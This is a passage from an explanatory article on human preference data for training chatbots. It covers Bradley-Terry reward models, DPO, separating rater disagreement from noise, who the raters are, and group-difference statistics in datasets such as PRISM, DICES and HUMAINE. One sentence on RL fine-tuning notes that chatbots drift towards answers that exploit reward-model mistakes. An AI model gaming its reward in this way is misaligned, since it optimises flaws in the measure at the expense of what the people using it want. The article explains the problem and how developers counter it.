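# Group differences, biases and inconsistent judgements in human preference data

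## Preference data and the reward models trained on them

Preference data record which of several AI answers a person preferred, or how that person rated them. Companies that build chatbots collect them because nobody can write a rule that tells a computer what makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. The best-known way to improve a chatbot with these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A single dataset combines the choices of many people, called raters, whose cultures and social groups may want different things from a chatbot. Most people also share certain biases, such as a liking for long answers, and the same rater may choose differently on a second look.

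*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a simple preference record from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer.

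The training described below uses the prompt, the two candidate answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have preferred the second answer because it was right (Zuma left office in 2018), cautious or longer, and the recorded choice would be the same in each case. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

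### From the choice to the chatbot

The developer next trains a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The developer usually starts with a base model, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, then replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. Training adjusts the whole model until its scores fit the raters' choices.

"Fit" needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. Write a for the score of answer A and b for the score of answer B. Then

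P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater chooses A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%; two points give 88% and three points 95%. So if the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.5 and the Zuma answer 1.5, about 73 raters in 100 should choose the Ramaphosa answer. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so 102.5 and 101.5 would lead to the same prediction, and a score means nothing by itself. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices do not determine how a score on one prompt compares with a score on another.

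For each record, the training program calculates a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer one point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and at three points lower it is 3.05, so confident mistakes are penalised most heavily. Where many raters have judged the same pair, the total penalty is smallest when the gap between the two scores reproduces their percentages. Training therefore moves the gap towards 1 if 73 out of 100 raters chose the same answer, and towards 0 if 50 did.

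In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A chatbot trained only to maximise this score tends to drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot moves away from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise between score and penalty is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

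That expression implies that a moderate lean among raters can become near-certain behaviour in the chatbot. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, a β of 1 makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, which is the same 73-to-27 split as among the raters. A β of 0.1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

Some methods don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the choices. But DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. It calculates each answer's score from the chatbot's own probabilities, so any problems with the formula also affect DPO.

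RLHF is now only one part of a chatbot's later training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. AI models now supply some of the preference judgements too, but the leading companies do not publish what proportion.

### What the formula takes for granted

Anyone who fits Bradley-Terry scores to a set of choices assumes three things about the raters. First, each answer has one score, which rules out a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Second, the same scores hold for every rater, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls the "preference homogeneity assumption". Third, raters go against the scores at random, often when two answers are close in score and seldom when they are far apart,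 regardless of who the rater is or which answer came first on the screen.

Liu and colleagues describe a common way to loosen the formula, which is to multiply the score gap by a number representing the rater's reliability. With a gap of 1, a rater whose reliability is 2 picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and one whose reliability is 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This handles carelessness reasonably well. It helps much less with a rater who wants something different, because any positive reliability leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so that rater's considered choices look like careless ones.

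These assumptions rest on two older ones, that people have preferences at all and that someone can measure them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace both through centuries of philosophy and economics in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers argue much more about how to combine raters' choices than about whether a given choice expressed a preference. They accept that the standard picture is a fair approximation when one answer is clearly better, which is probably true of the South African example but may well not be true of a cautious reply to a contested moral question.

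### The 50-50 split

If 100 raters each compare the same two answers once, and 50 choose A while 50 choose B, the reward model learns to give both answers the same score. These votes don't show whether the raters fall into two groups with opposite preferences or have no clear preference and would choose inconsistently if asked again.

The same 100 records, split evenly between answers A and B, could come from any of three populations. In one, half the people always want A and the other half always want B. In another, everyone is guessing. In the third, everyone picks whichever answer comes first, on a website that puts A first for half of them. A developer ought to treat these populations differently. A divided population is a reason to consider giving different people different answers, guessing is noise to average away, and picking the first answer is a fault in the procedure.

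Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this, leaving aside the order of the answers. Count a choice of A as 1, a choice of B as −1 and "no preference" as 0. For a given pair of answers they define:

- μ, the overall lean: the average response across all raters, from −1 to 1.
- τ, lasting disagreement: how much raters differ in their own long-run averages, measured as a variance.
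- α, hidden ties: the share of responses that would have been "no preference" if the form had offered it.

When each anonymous rater makes one forced choice, and those without a preference pick at random, the share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2, so μ can be calculated from the data. For α and τ, the data give only upper limits: α is at most 1 − |μ|, and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². If the choices split evenly, μ is 0 and lasting disagreement (τ) can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

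Even a clear majority barely narrows the possible values of τ. If 70% of choices are for A, then μ is 0.4, but τ is 0 if every rater picks A seven times in ten, and 0.84 if 70% of raters always pick A and 30% always pick B. A million single choices, each from a different rater, would measure the 70% very precisely but leave τ as uncertain as before. Shirali and colleagues prove a related limit: no method can reliably determine from anonymous choices which answer has the highest average score across different types of rater.

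### Why agreement statistics do not settle it

The usual check on the quality of such data is agreement between raters. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters make the same choice. It flatters the data when one label is very common. If 85% of all labels say "faithful" and 15% say "unfaithful", two judges who hand out labels at random in those proportions will agree about 75% of the time. Chance-corrected measures, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, allow for this. Kappa is

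(raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The correction can be large. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives figures for four AI judges who labelled legal answers as faithful to their sources or not. Raw agreement was 84.3%, which sounds good, but chance agreement was 74.7%, and kappa comes to 0.379.

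When raters choose between two answers shown in shuffled order, chance agreement is 50%. In the 50-50 example, two randomly chosen raters agree about half the time, so kappa is about 0. This is true whether the population is divided, guessing, or picking whichever answer appears first.

Agreement can also be low when all raters want the same thing. If they all give two answers the same scores, and those scores differ by 1, each rater picks the better answer 73% of the time. Two raters then agree only 61% of the time (0.73 squared plus 0.27 squared), and kappa is about 0.21. Agreement this low is therefore not evidence that the raters have different values.

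### Data that can tell the explanations apart

The most direct remedy is to ask raters the same question again and measure how often they make the same choice, which is called retest agreement. It is 100% in the divided population and 50% among guessers. For the cases in between, Saravanan and colleagues show that half of τ is exactly the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. If different raters disagree 50% of the time and individual raters contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 0.6. The same comparison works with chance-corrected measures. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), for example, uses Krippendorff's alpha both between raters and between each rater's earlier and later labels.

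The rule holds only if raters answer the second time without relying on their first answer. Someone who remembers the first choice and repeats it to seem consistent will look more settled than they are. The estimate is also rough in small samples. With 100 repeated questions and retest agreement near 50%, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 5 percentage points, which alone makes τ uncertain by about 0.1.

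A rater who always picks the first answer will choose the same answer again if a repeated comparison keeps the same order, and so will look like someone with a firm opinion. Reversing the order reveals the habit, because the rater will then switch answers. Shuffling the order is not enough on its own, because these raters will then produce the same ambiguous even split. The dataset also has to record which answer each rater saw first.

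A "no preference" button distinguishes people whose judgement wavers between A and B from people who see no reason to prefer either and choose only because the form requires it. Repeating the question cannot separate these two groups. Some forms omit the option by design. Lambert describes early RLHF work that used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, which has no midpoint because the number of points is even. The table shows what each check would find in four idealised populations, all of which split 50-50 when each person chooses once.

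| Population | Same question again, same order | Same question again, order reversed | "No preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always want A, half always want B | Same choice every time | Same choice every time | Nobody uses it |
| Everyone wavers | Same choice half the time | Same choice half the time | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference | Same choice half the time | Same choice half the time | Everyone uses it |
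| Everyone picks the first answer | Same choice every time | Opposite choice every time | Hard to predict |

Repeated judgements cost money, and Ghafouri and colleagues observe that most widely used preference datasets lack them. Asking each rater several different questions is a partial substitute, provided the dataset links each person's choices. For example, raters might compare 20 pairs, each with a short and a long answer of similar quality. If everyone guesses, about 96% of raters will choose the long answer between 6 and 14 times. If raters are divided over length, their counts will cluster near 0 and 20. The weakness is that someone must decide that the 20 pairs test the same thing. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each choice to just one other by the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

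Knowing which group each rater belongs to can reveal a division without repeated judgements from the same rater. If 90% of raters in one country choose A and 90% in another choose B, the even split in the pooled data comes from disagreement between the countries rather than from guessing. But an even split within each country doesn't show that raters were guessing, because each may be sharply divided along a line that nobody recorded, such as religion or profession.

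None of these checks shows why a stable disagreement exists. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own reading consistently and pass every repeat test. They seem to want different things from a chatbot, but they may only have understood the word differently. To find out, a researcher has to ask them what they took it to mean, or test statistically whether the rating question works the same way in each group.

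## Who is asked, and which answers they choose between

Developers can explain some disagreement by repeating questions and recording each rater's group, but only disagreement among the people they recruited, about the answers those people saw. If no religious people took part, or if every candidate answer was secular, later analysis cannot show what religious users would have preferred.

### Where the raters come from

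Many developers hire contractors, often through a labelling company, and train them to apply written guidelines, which partly shape their choices. Others pay members of the public for short tasks on websites such as Prolific, or collect votes from users of a free chatbot, who tend to be enthusiasts. A few try to recruit samples that match a country's population. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe two well-known collections of user conversations, Chatbot Arena and WildChat, as the product of narrow communities that lean towards coding and other practical tasks.

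Developers must also decide how many raters to hire, what qualifications to ask for, and whether to remove people who give too many unexpected answers. This removes careless raters, but also careful ones whose values differ from the majority's. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often give only partial reasons for such decisions, or none.

Public datasets vary widely in how many people they draw on. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares PRISM and the paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, with HH, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

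| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links each choice to a rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Most of the choices in HH came from 28 people. HH does not show which rater made which choice, so researchers cannot use it for checks that need several choices by the same person. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that few datasets have demographic records as detailed as PRISM's. It uses PRISM's records to test sortition, the selection of a representative panel by lottery.

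### What companies disclose

Commercial datasets are harder to assess because companies publish little about their raters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but greater secrecy may not explain the whole fall, because many of the questions and the list of companies also changed. Training data was among the topics companies were least open about.

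Three of the index's questions cover data that people produce for the company: where it comes from, what instructions the workers receive, and how the company pays and protects them. Anthropic scored zero on all three in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. It said it used internal teams and outside vendors, but called further details proprietary. It had published instructions for raters in earlier research, but the assessors could not tell whether these were still in use. It described protections for workers but not their pay.

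Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that workers from "data work platforms" help with "preference selection". The passage does not give their number, countries or backgrounds. Anthropic says on its page about a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that the training data may include users' feedback. If any of that feedback serves as preference data, the raters also include users who chose to give it.

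A company could get full marks on the index without reporting its raters' age, religion or politics, although it would have to name any country that supplies at least a quarter of the workers.

### PRISM and the choice of participants

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM partly to find out how much it matters who is asked. In late 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Two groups roughly matched the British and American populations on age, gender and ethnicity. They spread the remaining places across the other regions of the world by quota, but the participants as a whole still skewed White, Western and educated.

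Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their values and how a chatbot should behave. They then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to the opening message in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two replies at each turn. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

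Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they discussed. For example, participants in the US raised abortion more often than those in any other region. But people of very different backgrounds also asked the same things. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

Model rankings changed with the participants' location. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. However, rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

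In their most direct test of whether it matters who is asked, Kirk and colleagues imagined a small group choosing one chatbot for everybody. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched samples, as well as groups of 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model it rated highest on average. They then looked at how well that choice suited the whole population and the people the group left out.

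Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the US, all-male groups chose models that were worse for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size did. All-white groups seemed to choose slightly better than mixed groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white, a loss that developers would miss if they looked only at the average.

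No group could have found a model that suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it was among the opening replies, while random choice among four replies would give 25%. These results come from people choosing between finished chatbots, all from 2023 or earlier, and do not measure how much a reward model would change if different people supplied its training data.

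### When all the candidate answers are alike

Even a perfectly representative sample of raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If a model writes four replies and all are secular, a religious rater must still pick one, and may pick the warmest or the longest. The reward model then learns about warmth or length but not about faith, however many religious raters take part.

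Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing what people chose with what models wrote. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw, in a local language, 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help with stage fright.

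Every prompt came with four short answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta, where most of the research team worked. One was the model's default answer, and the other three followed instructions to express different values. The researchers selected these three by hand so that two were at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was in between.

For 70% of the prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

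- Traditional versus secular-rational values: religion, family ties and respect for authority at one end, reason and openness to social change at the other.
- Survival versus self-expression values: economic and physical security at one end, individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions at the other.

A choice counted as 1 if the answer was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, and 0.5 if it was balanced. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. Most people scored near the middle, but every country had a substantial number of people in each of the four combinations. The countries looked much alike, which is surprising because the two dimensions are known for separating countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday requests do not reveal those differences.

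The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more or less secular-rational (or self-expressive) than the balanced answer people had seen. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

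The study's headline figure is that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate this, the researchers took the lowest score any model received on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This method is generous to the models in one respect, because a person can count as matched even if no single model came close to their scores.

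A more serious problem is that each person's score is based on very few choices. Participants picked the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis excludes those choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, which gave that side two options. An American who saw 20 prompts would have seen about 14 on the two dimensions. If those were evenly divided, the exclusion would leave two or three choices on each dimension.

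Averages of so few choices vary widely by chance. If everyone made three counted choices on each dimension and picked at random among the three remaining answers, about 40% would score at or above the midpoint on both. The models' English scores were almost all above the midpoint, so the 41% is close to what guessing would produce. The 41% alone therefore doesn't show that the other 59% hold settled values that chatbots neglect. The evidence that the models lean one way is much stronger, because each model's score averages its answers to many prompts.

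### Making the candidate answers differ

Developers usually produce candidate answers by giving a model the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The model generates each answer independently, so values it rarely expresses by default are often missing from the set. Averaged across the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, only 15% of sets of four answers contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one.

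If the chance were the same for every prompt, 15% would mean about one answer in 25 was traditional, and a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt for a 60% chance of including one. More randomness did not reliably help, because differently worded answers can express the same values.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one answer makes similar answers less likely in the same set. Their version needs only a change of instructions:

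1. The developer sends the prompt once and asks the model for four answers that represent diverse values.
2. The model writes all four in one output. The earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing, so it is less likely to repeat them.
3. A program splits the output into separate answers and shows them to the rater, who chooses as usual.

With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, although the instructions mention neither value. For example, when GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four separate times, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one welcomed the break and another suggested spending five minutes on the task.

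The researchers next tested whether more varied answers improve training. They took prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4o as an artificial rater with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the most traditional answer. They trained two Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the results for the smaller model after training with DPO, which works directly on the choices.

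| Value the artificial rater preferred | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using 21 models instead of one made only a modest difference, and the result for self-expression was slightly worse. Negatively correlated answers helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models' answers already favoured. DPO trains a model on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, and four similar answers provide little contrast. Negatively correlated sampling did better than both alternatives in 31 of the 32 combinations of two models, four values and four training methods.

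The experiment had no human raters, and GPT-4o both made the choices and marked the results. This is reasonable for testing whether the candidate answers matter, but an 81% win rate only means that GPT-4o judged the new answers more traditional. People with traditional values might find them stilted or stereotyped. GPT-4o also scored only about 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension when tested on 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand.

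Zhang and colleagues accept that their case for the new method is weaker than their case against independent answers, because they tested only two broad dimensions. Independent sampling fails even on these. The new method succeeds on them but may still miss narrower disagreements, such as those between branches of one religion. It also depends on which values the model produces when asked for diverse ones, and these may leave out a contrast that matters to raters.

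The Community Alignment dataset uses this method, with an ordinary default answer added to the first set in each conversation. Its 3,603 raters are separate from the 15,000 survey participants and much less representative. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, but 69% of the Indian raters were men and 74% were under 35. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. All raters needed some English, partly so that auditors could read their explanations. The researchers also provide a subset of 2,215 raters balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education.

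### Native raters and synthetic preferences

A developer interested in particular cultures can instead write questions about them and ask native speakers to rate the answers. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) did this for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with 3,490 questions and answers from nine models. Existing datasets had few questions about everyday customs, which local people rarely think to explain, so international students wrote 646 more, taking ideas from online posts about culture shock. Native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness.

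Training on the best and worst answer to each question produced modest gains. The model Gemma2-9B improved from 6.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on Chinese questions, from 5.3 to 5.8 on Arabic ones and from 5.1 to 5.3 on Japanese ones. Mistral-7B, which started much lower, barely improved on the Chinese or Japanese questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps most when the model already has some knowledge of the culture.

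Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers gave the main ratings. When nine other native speakers rated a sample of the answers, agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92). That is plausible for questions about proverbs or table manners, where local people know the right answer. The agreement is much weaker evidence about contested values, especially for the Arab world, where only one extra person checked the ratings.

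*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds synthetic preferences from the Integrated Values Survey instead of recruiting raters. The survey holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries to questions about matters such as family, work and religion. *PLURAL* uses only the questions about what people ought to do or value, and selects 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. A language model is given each respondent's answers and demographic profile, and writes a user's request and two replies, one of which the respondent should prefer. A second step expands the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. This produces about 500,000 preferences, all in English.

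The method lets the researchers control both the people and the candidate answers, since every pair contains a deliberate contrast in values. To test the data, they trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries and compared the results with country profiles from GLOBE, an independent study of managers' cultural values. The average error fell by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). But the trained models still differed much less than the countries did, showing only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles.

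Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan whether the trained or original model's answer was more typical of values in their country. They chose the trained model's answer 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. However, someone may recognise an answer as typical of their country without wanting it from a chatbot.

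The biggest uncertainty is whether people's opinions in a survey predict which chatbot answers they will like. Countries differ along two dimensions in values surveys, but in the Community Alignment study their choices among everyday answers did not differ along those dimensions. PLURAL's invented requests are mostly dilemmas about values, and survey opinions may predict choices better there. Checking this would require having the survey respondents choose between the answers.

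## Testing for differences between cultural and demographic groups

Suppose 60% of the older raters in a dataset prefer answer A to answer B, but only 50% of the younger raters do. The two groups may want different things from a chatbot, but the gap could also come from chance, a few unusual raters, or differences in the questions the groups asked or how they interpreted the rating form.

These explanations are easiest to separate when people from every group judge the same material. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection that Google built this way, using conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Google recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in every combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, and all of them judged the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations. Each person answered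 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104 people's verdicts, just over 60% were "safe" and 33% "unsafe". Developers train models on ratings of single replies, like these, as well as on choices between two replies.

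### Agreement within and between groups

If a group has a view of its own, its members should agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this idea into three measures:

- In-group cohesion: how much members of the group agree with each other, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.
- Cross-group cohesion: a similar chance-corrected measure for pairs that consist of one member and one outsider.
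- Group association index: in-group cohesion divided by cross-group cohesion.

An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. In DICES, Latine raters had an in-group cohesion of 0.215 and a cross-group cohesion of 0.189, and dividing the first by the second gives an index of 1.14. White men had the highest index, 1.26, and chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had the lowest, 0.54, so they agreed more with outsiders than with each other. An index that low suggests that the label combines people who differ in some other way.

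A group may have a high index because its members are more careful, rather than because they hold a different view. If two groups had the same opinions but one was careless, cohesion might be 0.6 in the careful group, 0.27 in the careless one and 0.4 between them, which would give the careful group an index of 1.5. When two groups share the same opinions, cross-group cohesion is roughly the square root of the product of the two in-group figures. A real difference in opinion would make it lower. In DICES, cohesion was 0.187 among men and 0.160 among women, which predicts 0.173 between them if they share the same views. The actual figure was 0.175, so men as a whole seem to have been slightly more consistent than women, without disagreeing with them.

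Ordinary significance tests assume that every rating is independent, which is wrong when each person supplies 350 of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test instead:

1. A program keeps each rater's 350 ratings together but shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters.
2. It recalculates the measures for the shuffled groups.
3. It repeats this many times and counts how often a random group produces a result as extreme as the real one.

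The proportion in the last step is the p-value. The test accounts for group size, which matters here because only nine raters were White men.

### Many comparisons, many false alarms

In one DICES conversation, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers "Great! I will be here when you return!" Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching in the United States makes a real difference between the groups very plausible. The numbers alone are weaker evidence than they look, because even if race made no difference, a gap this wide would appear in about 3% of conversations that divide raters as evenly as this one. Anyone who searches 350 conversations may well find several such gaps by chance.

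Testing 20 groups at the usual threshold of 0.05 produces one false alarm on average, even if no group differs. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Many researchers prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is designed to limit false alarms to 5% of the results that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. Every result up to and including the last one below its threshold passes. If ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and seven above 0.1, only the smallest passes under Bonferroni, while the three smallest pass under Benjamini-Hochberg.

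Prabhakaran and colleagues tested ten single groups in DICES, such as women or Latine raters, and ten combinations of ethnicity and gender. They used three measures for each, giving 60 results, 17 of which had p-values below 0.05. Their p-values count only the tail on the side where the result fell, which doubles the rate of false alarms, so chance alone would produce about six such results. Only two results passed the Benjamini-Hochberg correction: the high index for White men, and high agreement between Latine women and everyone else, which is little evidence that Latine women hold a separate view. DICES probably contains differences by ethnicity and gender, but it gives only weak evidence about which groups differ.

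### Separating raters, items and groups

Agreement measures don't show which way a group leans or by how much. A regression can estimate both. In simplified form, Homan and colleagues use:

tendency to say "unsafe" = overall level + rater's strictness + conversation's riskiness + effects of the rater's groups

Leaving out the term for each rater can make the difference between groups look much more precise than it is. The 23 Black and 25 White raters in DICES supplied 16,800 ratings in total. Treating those ratings as independent gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for the difference between the groups in the share of conversations rated unsafe. If that share varies between raters with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 6 points, because the comparison is between 23 people and 25 people.

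Homan and colleagues applied their regression to DICES and a sister collection of 990 conversations, rated by people in the United States and India. The two collections had 252 raters in total. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, apart from higher estimates for a small mixed category of people who fitted none of the main ethnic groups, but combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation "unsafe", whereas South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one "safe". Averaging over all women would hide both results. The groups are small, however, with only 24 Asian raters of either gender outside the South Asian category. The findings on age are hard to use because older people gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ones according to a chart caption.

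The terms for raters and conversations accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%, mainly because the rater terms already accounted for stable differences between people. The added terms accounted for 28% of the variation by themselves, but this cannot all be attributed to demographics. The largest differences were between phases of data collection, which had mostly different raters and partly different conversations.

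### Scores for small groups

To test for group differences in comparisons between chatbots, analysts need a Bradley-Terry model in which scores can differ between groups. Fitting a separate model for each group would produce erratic scores for small groups, while giving every group the same scores would erase any differences. A hierarchical model uses a compromise called partial pooling. It estimates how much groups typically differ and pulls each group's scores towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with little data.

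For example, suppose a chatbot's true win rate varies between groups with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and one small group's result has a standard error of 4 points. If the chatbot wins 10 points more often in that group than overall, the best estimate of the true difference is 3²/(3² + 4²), or 36%, of 10 points, which is 3.6. With four times as many comparisons, the standard error falls to 2 and the estimate for the same 10-point difference rises to 6.9. Shrinking estimates in this way makes them more stable, but a small group with unusual preferences will look more typical than it is until enough of its members take part.

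In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used a hierarchical model in HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots. They recruited 22 groups by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots side by side. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

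For a participant comparing chatbots X and Y, the model first calculates X's advantage:

advantage = (skill of X − skill of Y) + (adjustment for X − adjustment for Y) / √3

Each adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one for the participant's age group, one for ethnicity and one for politics. Dividing by √3 keeps their combined effect on the same scale as a single adjustment. Then

P(X wins) = e^advantage / (e^advantage + e^(−advantage) + ν)

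where ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how common ties are. The model learns separately how much chatbots' scores vary by age, by ethnicity and by politics, and pools the groups accordingly.

Adding separate effects for age and politics assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Republican as on a Democrat. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption with tie rates, the share of comparisons that people called a tie. In the United States, addition worked well, and combinations of age and politics explained only 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups beyond their separate effects. For politics and ethnicity in Britain, the figure was 50%, and one combination's tie rate was 8.5 percentage points away from the prediction. But some British groups made very few comparisons. Black supporters of Reform UK made only 26, and a 10% tie rate from that many has a standard error of about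 6 points.

### Weighting to the census

A sample may also contain the wrong proportions of each group. Suppose people over 55 make up 15% of a sample but 35% of the population, and 40% of them prefer chatbot X, compared with 60% of younger people. In the raw sample, 57% prefer X. Post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of the population, lowers this to 53%. Petrova and colleagues do this with census figures for age, ethnicity and politics.

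Weighting corrects only the proportions. It assumes that the older people in the sample resemble those who are not in it, which is questionable when participants find paid studies through a website. In this study, the weights also leave out characteristics such as education and gender.

### How much the rankings move by chance

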